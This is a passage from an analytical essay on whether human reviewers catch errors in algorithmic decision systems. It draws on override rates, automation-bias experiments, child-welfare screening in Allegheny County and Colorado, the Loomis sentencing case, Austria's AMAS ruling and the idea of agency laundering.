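| Overrides at random, poor system | 100 | 30 | 3 | 97 | 27 | 124 |

The override rate is 3 per cent in every row. In the last row, clerks who choose 30 flags at random would on average overturn three wrong ones and 27 correct ones, leaving more wrong outcomes than the 100 the system produced unaided. If an agency reports only its override rate, readers can't tell which of the three kinds of review it has.

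An override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. The Polish counsellors overrode about six profiles in every 1,000, so they can have corrected at most that many by overriding. If the tool misjudged more people than that, some of its mistakes went uncorrected. Only rechecking the profiles could show how many it misjudged, which is why the Michigan audit of fraud findings is far more informative than any override rate.

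### Spanish police and the 95 per cent figure

The same difficulty arises in the debate over VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to score the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers then choose protective measures to match the score. At the lowest levels, this means an occasional discreet check on her.

Police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries a New York Times investigation. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence points the other way. The 95 per cent figure is widely repeated but may rest on few measurements. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, also makes it a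 headline finding of its external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. A summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score in 5 per cent of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. That would fit the Polish experience, though the auditors warn that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, according to Spanish government figures. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the New York Times found that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk.

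Those 55 deaths do not by themselves show that officers should have overridden 55 scores. Suppose 90,000 women had low scores and one in 3,000 of them was killed, while 10,000 had high scores and one in 500 was killed. Thirty of the 50 deaths would be among women with low scores, even though women with high scores faced six times the risk. To judge the officers, someone would have to check each file for what they knew on the day. The interior ministry's own figures on repeat harm are slightly better evidence. About 8 per cent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those rated at "low" risk reported being harmed again. Fourteen per cent is high for a group called low risk, and officers had the chance to raise every one of those scores.

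Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early years, takes a more favourable view of the high rate of agreement. He told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it greatly reduces the bias in their subjective judgements. If the score is usually better than an officer's hunch, accepting it 95 per cent of the time may be about right. Eticas is also worried about officers' biases, but it argues that without clear instructions on when to step in, officers may bring bias back into the system, and a woman's score may depend on who takes her statement.

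A researcher with access to the records could settle much of this disagreement by comparing what later happened to women whose scores officers raised with what happened to similar women whose scores they left alone. Raised scores bring extra protection, which would complicate the comparison because it should prevent some attacks. Eticas (2024) offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit. Officials received the offer well, but the audit never took place.

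### Automation bias

Green explains that automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow the system's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

The clerk who confirms the warehouse worker's flag despite having her payslips on the desk commits an error of commission. A Spanish officer who hears a woman describe a threat to her life and then relies on a low score comes closer to an error of omission, because the low score amounts to no alarm. Review requirements mostly guard against errors of commission, because a reviewer usually sees only the cases the system has flagged. At a threshold of 80, the benefits agency's software misses 300 fraudulent claims each month, and no clerk looks at them.

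Green's examples from policing and the courts, all from before 2022, show people erring in opposite directions. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode their risk scores, often to detain defendants the tool would have released. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A reform that only made officials more willing to override would help in London but could do harm in the American courts. Reviewers need to be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Experiments can measure this ability because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong.

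### What experiments on reviewers have found

Older experiments had already given reason to doubt that reviewers catch machine errors. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people online to make predictions with help from either an algorithm or an equally accurate participant. People chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and that share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so allowing adjustments increased uptake while making decisions worse. The increase in uptake is modest, but it directly supports Green's further claim that human review makes a system easier to adopt.

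More reassuringly, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert when other information pointed against it. This held in all three of the paper's experiments, which were run in the Netherlands and concerned decisions on teachers' employment. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

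This is evidence against a special deference to machines. It is weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors, because people who accept bad advice from experts and algorithms alike would also show no special deference. Participants in the second experiment also showed what the researchers call "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made them more careful, since the Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

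For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the EU's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

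This is the most troubling result for anyone who relies on human review to prevent bias, but it is to be expected, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A recommendation to hire one man over one woman may be sound, and a pattern may appear only across hundreds of decisions. A reviewer who sees one case at a time lacks the information to find it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong put less effort into the review and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Filling in a form to reject a recommendation, as an IPIC official does, is a different task, but the result makes Privacy International's suspicion more plausible. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical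 of AI caught errors more reliably than those favourable to it.

Reliance also seems to build up over time. Spatola's opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave bad guidance, people were less able to notice even obvious errors. The piece gives no sample or effect sizes, so the size of the danger is hard to judge. It still matters for casework, because a clerk may see thousands of correct flags before a wrong one that seriously harms someone.

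Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and machines working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The loss was small, at 0.23 of a standard deviation, and was averaged over very different tasks, so it does not show that people are useless beside a machine.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

Reviewers who trust a system too easily may check it more carefully if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 participants in a simulated control room where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced but did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

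A recent trial with doctors is less encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, an adjusted gap of 14 percentage points. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. It does show that erroneous advice substantially lowered scores even among doctors trained to evaluate it, who have far more expertise than most benefits clerks.

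Explanations also have a mixed record, although legislators often assume that a reviewer who sees the system's reasons will spot the bad ones. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a real incentive to look closely. For the clerk handling the warehouse worker's case, a list of the 30 factors behind a score of 84 would probably fail that test. A line saying "two employers in June: Smith Storage, Smith Logistics" might pass, because it identifies the one fact worth checking by phone.

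Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output looks more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 participants made choices about nutrition. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The approach also undoes much of the saving that leads agencies to buy a system, because clerks have to investigate each claim before seeing its score, which they don't have time to do at 28 flags a day.

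### From the laboratory to the caseload

Experiments leave out much of what happened in Poland. Participants in an online experiment have no supervisor who will question an override, no queue in the corridor and nobody whose benefits depend on their answer. The experiments therefore mostly measure whether people can tell good outputs from bad ones when little is at stake. The Polish counsellors' behaviour suggests that many officials who can tell the difference will still approve bad outputs. Errors are also common in experiments, because researchers need enough of them to measure how often people catch them. The doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half their cases, and it is harder to stay alert when a system is wrong once in 200 cases.

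Some of the differences favour caseworkers, who know their district, can ring an employer and may have met the family. They can't use any of this in an experiment that puts all the evidence on one screen. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many erroneous risk scores, which Green acknowledges as an exception to the pattern he describes.

Experiments and field cases show that reviewers miss many errors under the conditions agencies usually give them, and that training or explanations alone do not fix this. These findings do not fully support Green's strongest claim, that people are "unable" to provide reliable oversight. Hardly anyone has tested reviewers on real cases with enough time, the underlying records and no penalty for dissent, so the evidence does not show that they would do as badly. An agency that says its staff are the exception may be correct, but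 it needs evidence from its own caseload.

Even an ideal reviewer will miss some errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who checks each output as it appears from those who monitor the system's behavior across many cases. A clerk reading one file is unlikely to discover that the fraud software fails whenever a firm changes its name, but an analyst looking at a month's flags might notice that unusually many came from the same few employers.

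Agencies could also measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. The benefits agency could add 50 flags it knows to be wrong to the clerks' ordinary work, without putting any real claimant at risk, and count how many the clerks cancel.

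## Staff discretion in child-abuse screening

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a version of this test. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. For roughly its first year and a half, the model gave some families the wrong score, and researchers could later compare staff decisions with the scores it should have given. Green acknowledges this case as an exception to his pattern, so the size of the exception matters.

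### From a phone call to a default investigation

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, but the county chooses which of the other reports, mostly about neglect, to investigate. When a teacher, relative or police officer calls the hotline, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Both see the output of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county introduced in August 2016, but the investigators who visit families do not.

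The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. The model predicts only whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Removal is an official decision and only a proxy for harm, much as recovered money was a proxy for fraud in the invented benefits agency.

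The model uses records of earlier reports, court and jail contact, and other public services. It uses almost no information about the call itself, apart from a broad category such as "neglect" that the county added in 2018. Staff normally see one score from 1 to 20, which is the highest child's score if a report involves several children.

In the tool's first version, a removal score of 18 or more marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the county would investigate unless a supervisor overrode the flag and documented the reasons. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the later rule. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, a "High Risk Protocol" message replaces the number, and only a supervisor can stop the investigation. If the score is below 11 and no child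 is under 12, the screen displays a recommendation not to investigate, but staff can investigate anyway without anyone's approval, so it is easier to override the tool to add an investigation than to stop one.

### Wrong scores on real families

The fault was in the database queries that fed the model. They sometimes returned zero instead of the actual count, so the model could score a family with three earlier reports as if it had none, although the screener could open the records and see all three.

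De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30 per cent of the rest. If staff had just followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. Investigators never saw the scores, so this is decent evidence that the screeners had spotted real problems.

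Staff did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. In the top band, they investigated 66 per cent of all reports flagged for a default investigation and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Supervisors stopped the other 43 per cent of mistaken flags. Some of the investigations that followed a mistaken flag may have been justified, because a family whose correct score was 17 would not trigger the flag but the caller's account might still warrant a visit. Even so, discretion did more for children whose danger the tool had understated than for families it had wrongly placed under suspicion. The warehouse worker in the benefits example was also wrongly placed under suspicion.

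The staff were well placed to catch the fault. They had the underlying records and the caller's account, and they had done the job before the tool existed. They could also notice the fault by opening a file. By contrast, if a model has the right data but gives too much weight to, say, an old jail record, nothing in the file will look wrong.

Staff may not have been checking the tool at all. A screener who decides before running the score will tend to agree with the correct score whatever the screen shows. Some researchers who observed the screeners describe them making a recommendation first, while others from largely the same team describe the score as one of the things screeners consider. The tool clearly had some influence. Before its introduction, staff investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such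 reports. The overall rate of investigation stayed at around 45 per cent.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was nine points.

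Shortly before the paper was due to appear at a conference, the county told the team that its analysts used different data and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything with the corrected data and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures.

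| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' gap is well under half the tool's, which supports the original paper's main claim, but it is almost the same as the gap before the tool was introduced. Discretion seems to have kept the tool from widening the existing gap without doing much to narrow it.

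A difference in the number of investigations also weakens the comparison, and the correction made that difference larger. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers carried out. In the corrected data, it would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of the Black and white children, while the workers investigated about 47 per cent. Some of the difference between the gaps may therefore come from the different investigation rates, although in the original data the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried.

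A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because workers could narrow it by skipping children who needed a visit. The original analysis found that the tool alone would have been right 51.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent for the workers. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Both analyses count an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, but the decision to investigate itself affects whether those things happen.

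Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The racial gap was 10.9 points before the tool and fell by 3.3 points afterward. This is a larger fall than in the table, but the researchers counted reports instead of children and covered a much longer period. The overall gap later widened again, but the gap among families with the highest scores fell the most, by six points, and that improvement lasted.

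The default investigation usually applies to those families, so the default seems to deserve more credit than discretion. Staff also probably contributed by investigating more high-scoring white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that investigations of high-scoring children rose for both races, and slightly more for white children. That is fairer, but it does not help a Black family that the tool has wrongly flagged. It also complicates the case for giving staff more freedom, because the discretion that lets a supervisor spare a family from a mistaken flag also lets staff treat similar families differently.

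### What the screeners knew and what they feared

In 2021, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the county's hotline office. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), reports that staff could catch errors because they had information that the model lacked. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the father's record, because they knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report could push the score up. In another case, staff ordered an investigation despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative.

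Hotline staff knew much less about the tool. The county publishes the tool's documentation but deliberately told staff little, fearing that they would adjust the data they entered to get the score they wanted. One screener asked the visiting researcher what information the tool used. Staff guessed at scores as a game, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned a good deal this way but also made mistakes, such as thinking that more people in a report meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although nothing had apparently changed.

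Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default. Nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one, and some admitted to following the tool against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one supervisor explained. Staff had to write an explanation when they overrode the tool but not when they agreed with it. Privacy International found the same imbalance in the Home Office's IPIC. The designers had hoped writing the explanation would make staff reflect, but staff found it tedious. When they used it to report problems with a score, they tended to get replies explaining why the score was right.

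The workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. If they were right, the favourable results may be out of date, because the data on the software fault end in 2017 and Cheng and colleagues' data end in 2018. At least four of the nine screeners interviewed in 2021 had never done the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues had raised the concern that newer staff might be worse at spotting wrong scores because they had less practice judging a family from the raw records.

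The county has consistently said that people make the decisions. Officials told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that the tool was not meant to replace human decision-making, and the county's current page describes it as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". This accurately describes who has the final say. Supervisors stopped about a third of the flagged reports in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21 per cent, but they counted children instead of reports and used recalculated scores.

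However, "support" is a poor description of the default, which the page's account of how the tool works does not mention. A score that starts an investigation unless a supervisor objects in writing does more than inform staff, especially when analysts count the objections. Kawakami and colleagues' evidence of pressure comes from 13 people's impressions and doesn't show that managers ever set a quota, but workers who believe there is a quota may act as though there were one.

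### What a worker risks either way

If a supervisor overrides a default investigation and a parent later injures the child, the file will contain a high-risk warning, the supervisor's approval of the override and a written explanation of why the warning did not matter. If the supervisor instead follows the default and the allegation turns out to be false, the file will show that the supervisor followed protocol. The family bears most of the burden in that case, because a stranger inspects their home and questions the child's teachers in a process that can last 60 days.

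A supervisor who approves an unnecessary investigation may still hear about it from colleagues. One supervisor told the researchers that investigators had complained about being sent to families who did not need a visit. The supervisor had privately agreed with them but felt obliged to follow the protocol, and could not easily explain why because investigators do not see the score. Such complaints are unpleasant but much less frightening than having to account for an injured child. A low score has the opposite effect, because a screener who decides not to investigate can point to it if something goes wrong. A screener who investigates despite a low score risks little more than wasting an investigator's time.

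Workers in Allegheny County feared that managers would accuse them of ignoring the tool, whether or not a child came to harm. The procedure gives them reason to fear this, and the fear matches the incentive to accept outputs that the EDPS described. But none of the studies discussed here reports that the county disciplined a worker, or that the public blamed one, for overriding or following a score. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the researchers studied screening decisions and office practice, not personnel files or inquiries into children's deaths. The Allegheny studies therefore support only part of the argument about blame. They document workers' fear of being accused, but no case in which a worker took the blame for a harm while the people who chose the tool escaped it.

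### Similar tools elsewhere

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare. According to Cheng and colleagues, Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped privately built tools after brief trials because of high error rates and because nobody outside the companies could see how the tools worked. Los Angeles County then turned to the team behind the Allegheny tool for a replacement. Oregon abandoned its own tool in 2022. Allegheny still uses the AFST and advises other places considering similar tools.

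The same team also built tools for counties in Colorado, where researchers have observed staff discretion without a default investigation. In Douglas County, small teams of caseworkers meet to discuss each report, and the county let researchers film some meetings soon after it introduced a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. The caseworkers were supposed to form an initial view, then look at the score and take it into account. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

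When the score matched their view, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. When it didn't, they usually found a reason to discount it. Some of these reasons were good, such as that the score reflected a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Others came from misunderstanding the tool, as when caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. One team did worry that a supervisor might reverse its decision not to investigate "because of the score".

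This is close to the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it isn't reliable oversight either, because reviewers who dismiss every score they disagree with will ignore the tool's correct warnings along with its false alarms. The caseworkers had only just started using the tool and knew that researchers were filming them, so they may behave differently now.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in another Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, gave teams access to a score for a random selection of the families reported to them, with a total sample of 4,681. Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and did so in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. They investigated about the same share of families with or without it, but children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Hospital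 records are a much better test than removals from home, because the child-protection agency does not decide who is admitted.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the caller had just reported. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. That estimate relies on modelling, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide any cases by itself. If the estimate is right, it is an exception to the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' review.

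The trial comes close to the test that most research on reviewers lacks. The teams had the records, several colleagues to argue with and no default to override, although they had only minutes for each family. The trial did not measure how many wrong scores they caught, but its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot oversee an algorithm. The results also suggest that Allegheny might get more from its screeners' judgement if disagreeing with the tool were easier for them.

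## How agencies and vendors cite human review in their defence

If Grimon and Mills are right about Colorado, the county in their trial could truthfully praise both its score and its staff. Green complains that agencies and vendors praise the software to get it adopted, then defend it by praising the staff.

Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score, acknowledged that its software can make mistakes and advised agencies to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. Arnold Ventures, which developed a score for pretrial release decisions, stresses that judges do not have to follow it. Allegheny County describes its screening tool in much the same way.

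### When both claims can be true

The two claims seem to disagree about whether the software or the reviewer has better judgment. An agency buys a score because it expects the score to be more accurate and consistent than its staff, then relies on the same staff to notice when the score is wrong. Green borrows a phrase from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this one of the "ironies of automation". He adds that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own, so the reviewer has a harder job than the one the software took over.

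The conflict disappears if reviewers have information that the software lacks. Suppose clerks working alone get 200 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the software alone gets 120 wrong. If clerks who review the software's output correct 50 of its errors and wrongly change 20 correct results, 90 claims end up wrong, so review helps even though the software is more accurate than the clerks. If they correct 20 errors and wrongly change 50 correct results, 150 claims end up wrong, and the agency would do better without the review it cites as a safeguard.

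An agency that makes both claims therefore needs to know how often staff make errors on their own, how often the software does, and how often staff using the software do. A vendor's accuracy figures usually cover only the software.

Green argues that if an agency distrusts a score so much that it wants staff to override it often, it should improve the score or stop using it, and that if the score leaves out something important, the agency should add it. This is good advice when the errors follow a pattern, as when the invented fraud software double-counted jobs at renamed firms. It is less useful for facts that are rare or that nobody has entered in a database, such as a caller's description of a visiting relative. Such facts are the best reason to keep a reviewer, even when the score is very good.

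### *Loomis* and the sentence that would have been the same

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading police in Wisconsin in 2013. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, Judge Scott Horne gave him six years for the crimes and another two and a half for violating his parole. Horne said that the COMPAS assessment had identified Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".

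Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated his right to due process, either because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score's validity, or because the score took his gender into account (ABA Journal, *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*). The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), but the justices had concerns of their own.

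They worried that such scores might be inaccurate or biased, and required a list of known concerns to accompany each COMPAS report. They also worried that judges would rely on a score too heavily, so they allowed it to inform parts of a sentence but not determine them. Judges could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they could use it for other purposes, such as setting the conditions of supervision.

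Green's charge of circularity is part of a wider complaint that the ruling gives judges contradictory instructions. According to this complaint, judges should use the score because it is reliable but distrust it because it may not be, and they should let it improve their sentences without letting it change them.

The court has a better defence than Green allows. The finding that Horne would have imposed the same sentence anyway was used to decide whether Loomis should get a new hearing. Appeal courts often uphold a decision because disputed evidence made no difference to it, without implying that such evidence never should. Judges also routinely hear experts who may be wrong, and few people would think it contradictory to give judges both the testimony and reasons to be careful with it.

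How far this defence succeeds depends on what "determine" means. A judge who is unsure how closely to supervise an offender might choose lighter supervision because of a low score, a steady job and a supportive family. The score made the difference, but it was not the only reason. The court's rule is coherent and lets scores improve some decisions if the court meant only that a score must not be the sole or main reason. Green is right, however, if the court meant that a score must never make the difference.

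The court's reliance on discretion is weaker as a safeguard than as an argument. Horne had cited the score when he imposed the sentence, and it was after Loomis challenged the sentence that he said it would have been the same without the score. A judge may sincerely believe this and be mistaken, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated decisions, and he says they did not realise they were doing so.

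A judge's discretion also does little to make up for the secrecy of the scoring method. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the court pointed out that the score rests partly on a criminal record, which a defendant can verify. But a defendant who confirms that the record is correct still doesn't know how much each conviction added to the score, and neither does the judge who has to decide how far to trust it.

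equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, cites the ruling in the product's favour. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, on the company's website, says that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing" and that the score "was not determinative" in Loomis's case. The two statements are compatible, but together they are an odd recommendation to a potential buyer, since the court accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the score had not determined his sentence.

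### Austria's "second opinion"

Austrian courts spent five years considering whether an official's final say was enough to make a decision human. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system called AMAS in 2016. The system calculated a job seeker's chances of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period, using ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health, caring duties and previous career. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

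The AMS planned to give the most support to people in the middle group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group would have kept access to at least 90 per cent of support measures but not to expensive specialist training.

Green presents AMAS as an example of the double claim. The AMS praised the system's objectivity and precision, but when the public grew concerned, it called the result only a "second opinion" that an adviser had to review. Both claims could have been true, since a statistical model can summarise how thousands of similar people fared, and an adviser can ask about motivation, debts, addiction and housing, none of which AMAS considered.

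The AMS intended the AMAS result to be the starting point for the adviser's conversation with the job seeker, so "second opinion" was a generous description. A patient normally gets a second opinion after a first doctor has reached one independently, but advisers would have seen the AMAS result before forming their own view. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gives reason to avoid that order.

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. It acknowledged that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but objected that nobody outside the AMS could enforce them and that some advisers might still base a decision entirely on the score.

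The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It reasoned that Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers. The authority had argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court declined to consider whether the AMS prevented such misuse, which it treated as a separate question from whether the system was lawful. The ruling gives agencies a strong defence, because the written rule was enough regardless of how advisers might behave in practice.

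That defence lasted three years, until the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned the lower court's decision on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that an adviser's final say did not prevent AMAS from being an automated decision, since the lenders in SCHUFA had also had the final say. The test was whether the score was decisive in placing people in groups. Guidelines and training might show that advisers considered other things, but a score can be decisive without being the only factor.

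The Verwaltungsgerichtshof could not determine whether AMAS was in fact decisive, because the lower court had not established what else advisers took into account or how much weight they gave it. It sent the case back to the lower court to establish those facts.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, after examining the adviser's role in much more detail. An interview preceded every assessment. Advisers could see an explanation of the score and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The court concluded that their involvement was "not merely formal".

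PPC Land reports that Austrian offices tracked changes so that managers could step in if advisers routinely accepted the score. Monitoring of this kind makes it riskier for an adviser to agree without thinking, whereas monitoring in Poland discouraged counsellors from overriding the software.

But most of these findings describe rules, software and training. The AMS had been piloting AMAS since late 2018 but never made it compulsory nationwide, so nobody could observe how advisers would behave after using it for several years and seeing thousands of scores. The court saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines. Its ruling is a reasonable judgment on a well-designed plan, but it is weak evidence that the plan would have worked, especially since Polish counsellors could also override their software and almost never did.

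Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The victory was of little use to the AMS, whose head, Johannes Kopf, said the ban had forced it to delete everything, wiping out almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes him as saying that the AMS would not revive the project. He also said the ruling certified that the agency had acted lawfully, and he criticised those who had prejudged it.

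The adviser's final say made AMAS easier to defend, as Green's argument predicts. After 2023, however, the AMS could win only by showing that advisers had real power and the means to use it. If other courts follow the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, nominal review will protect agencies less, which will give them more reason to pay for competent reviewers.

### Agency laundering

Defending a system by pointing to its reviewer is not always wrong, since the reviewer may be very good. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a related practice that they consider wrong. Someone launders their agency, meaning their power to act, when they obscure their moral responsibility by having a technology or process act and letting it stop others from demanding an account of the bad results. Their examples include the algorithmic evaluation of teachers and risk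 assessment in criminal sentencing.

The definition has four parts, which the director of the invented benefits agency might meet as follows:

1. The director is morally responsible for something. In this case, it is the decision to lower the threshold to 80 and leave clerks 15 minutes for a check that takes 40.
2. The director has a technology or process take some action. The software flags the warehouse worker's claim, and the review procedure confirms the flag.
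3. The director lets this stop people from demanding an account. When legislators ask about the worker's lost benefit, the director replies that a trained member of staff made the decision, and the questions move on to the clerk.
4. The director's own responsibility is obscured as a result. Nobody asks who chose the threshold.

Leaders who delegate honestly still answer for handing work to software and staff. If the director told legislators, "I chose a threshold of 80 because we were under pressure to recover money, and I knew that clerks would have less time," the delegation might still be reckless. But it would not be laundering responsibility, because the legislators would know whom to question about the threshold.

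Laundering also differs from lying. The director's reply about the trained member of staff is true, but it misleads because it answers a question about the agency's choices with a fact about the clerk. A director could also lie without laundering, for instance by inventing a low error rate while taking full responsibility for the system.

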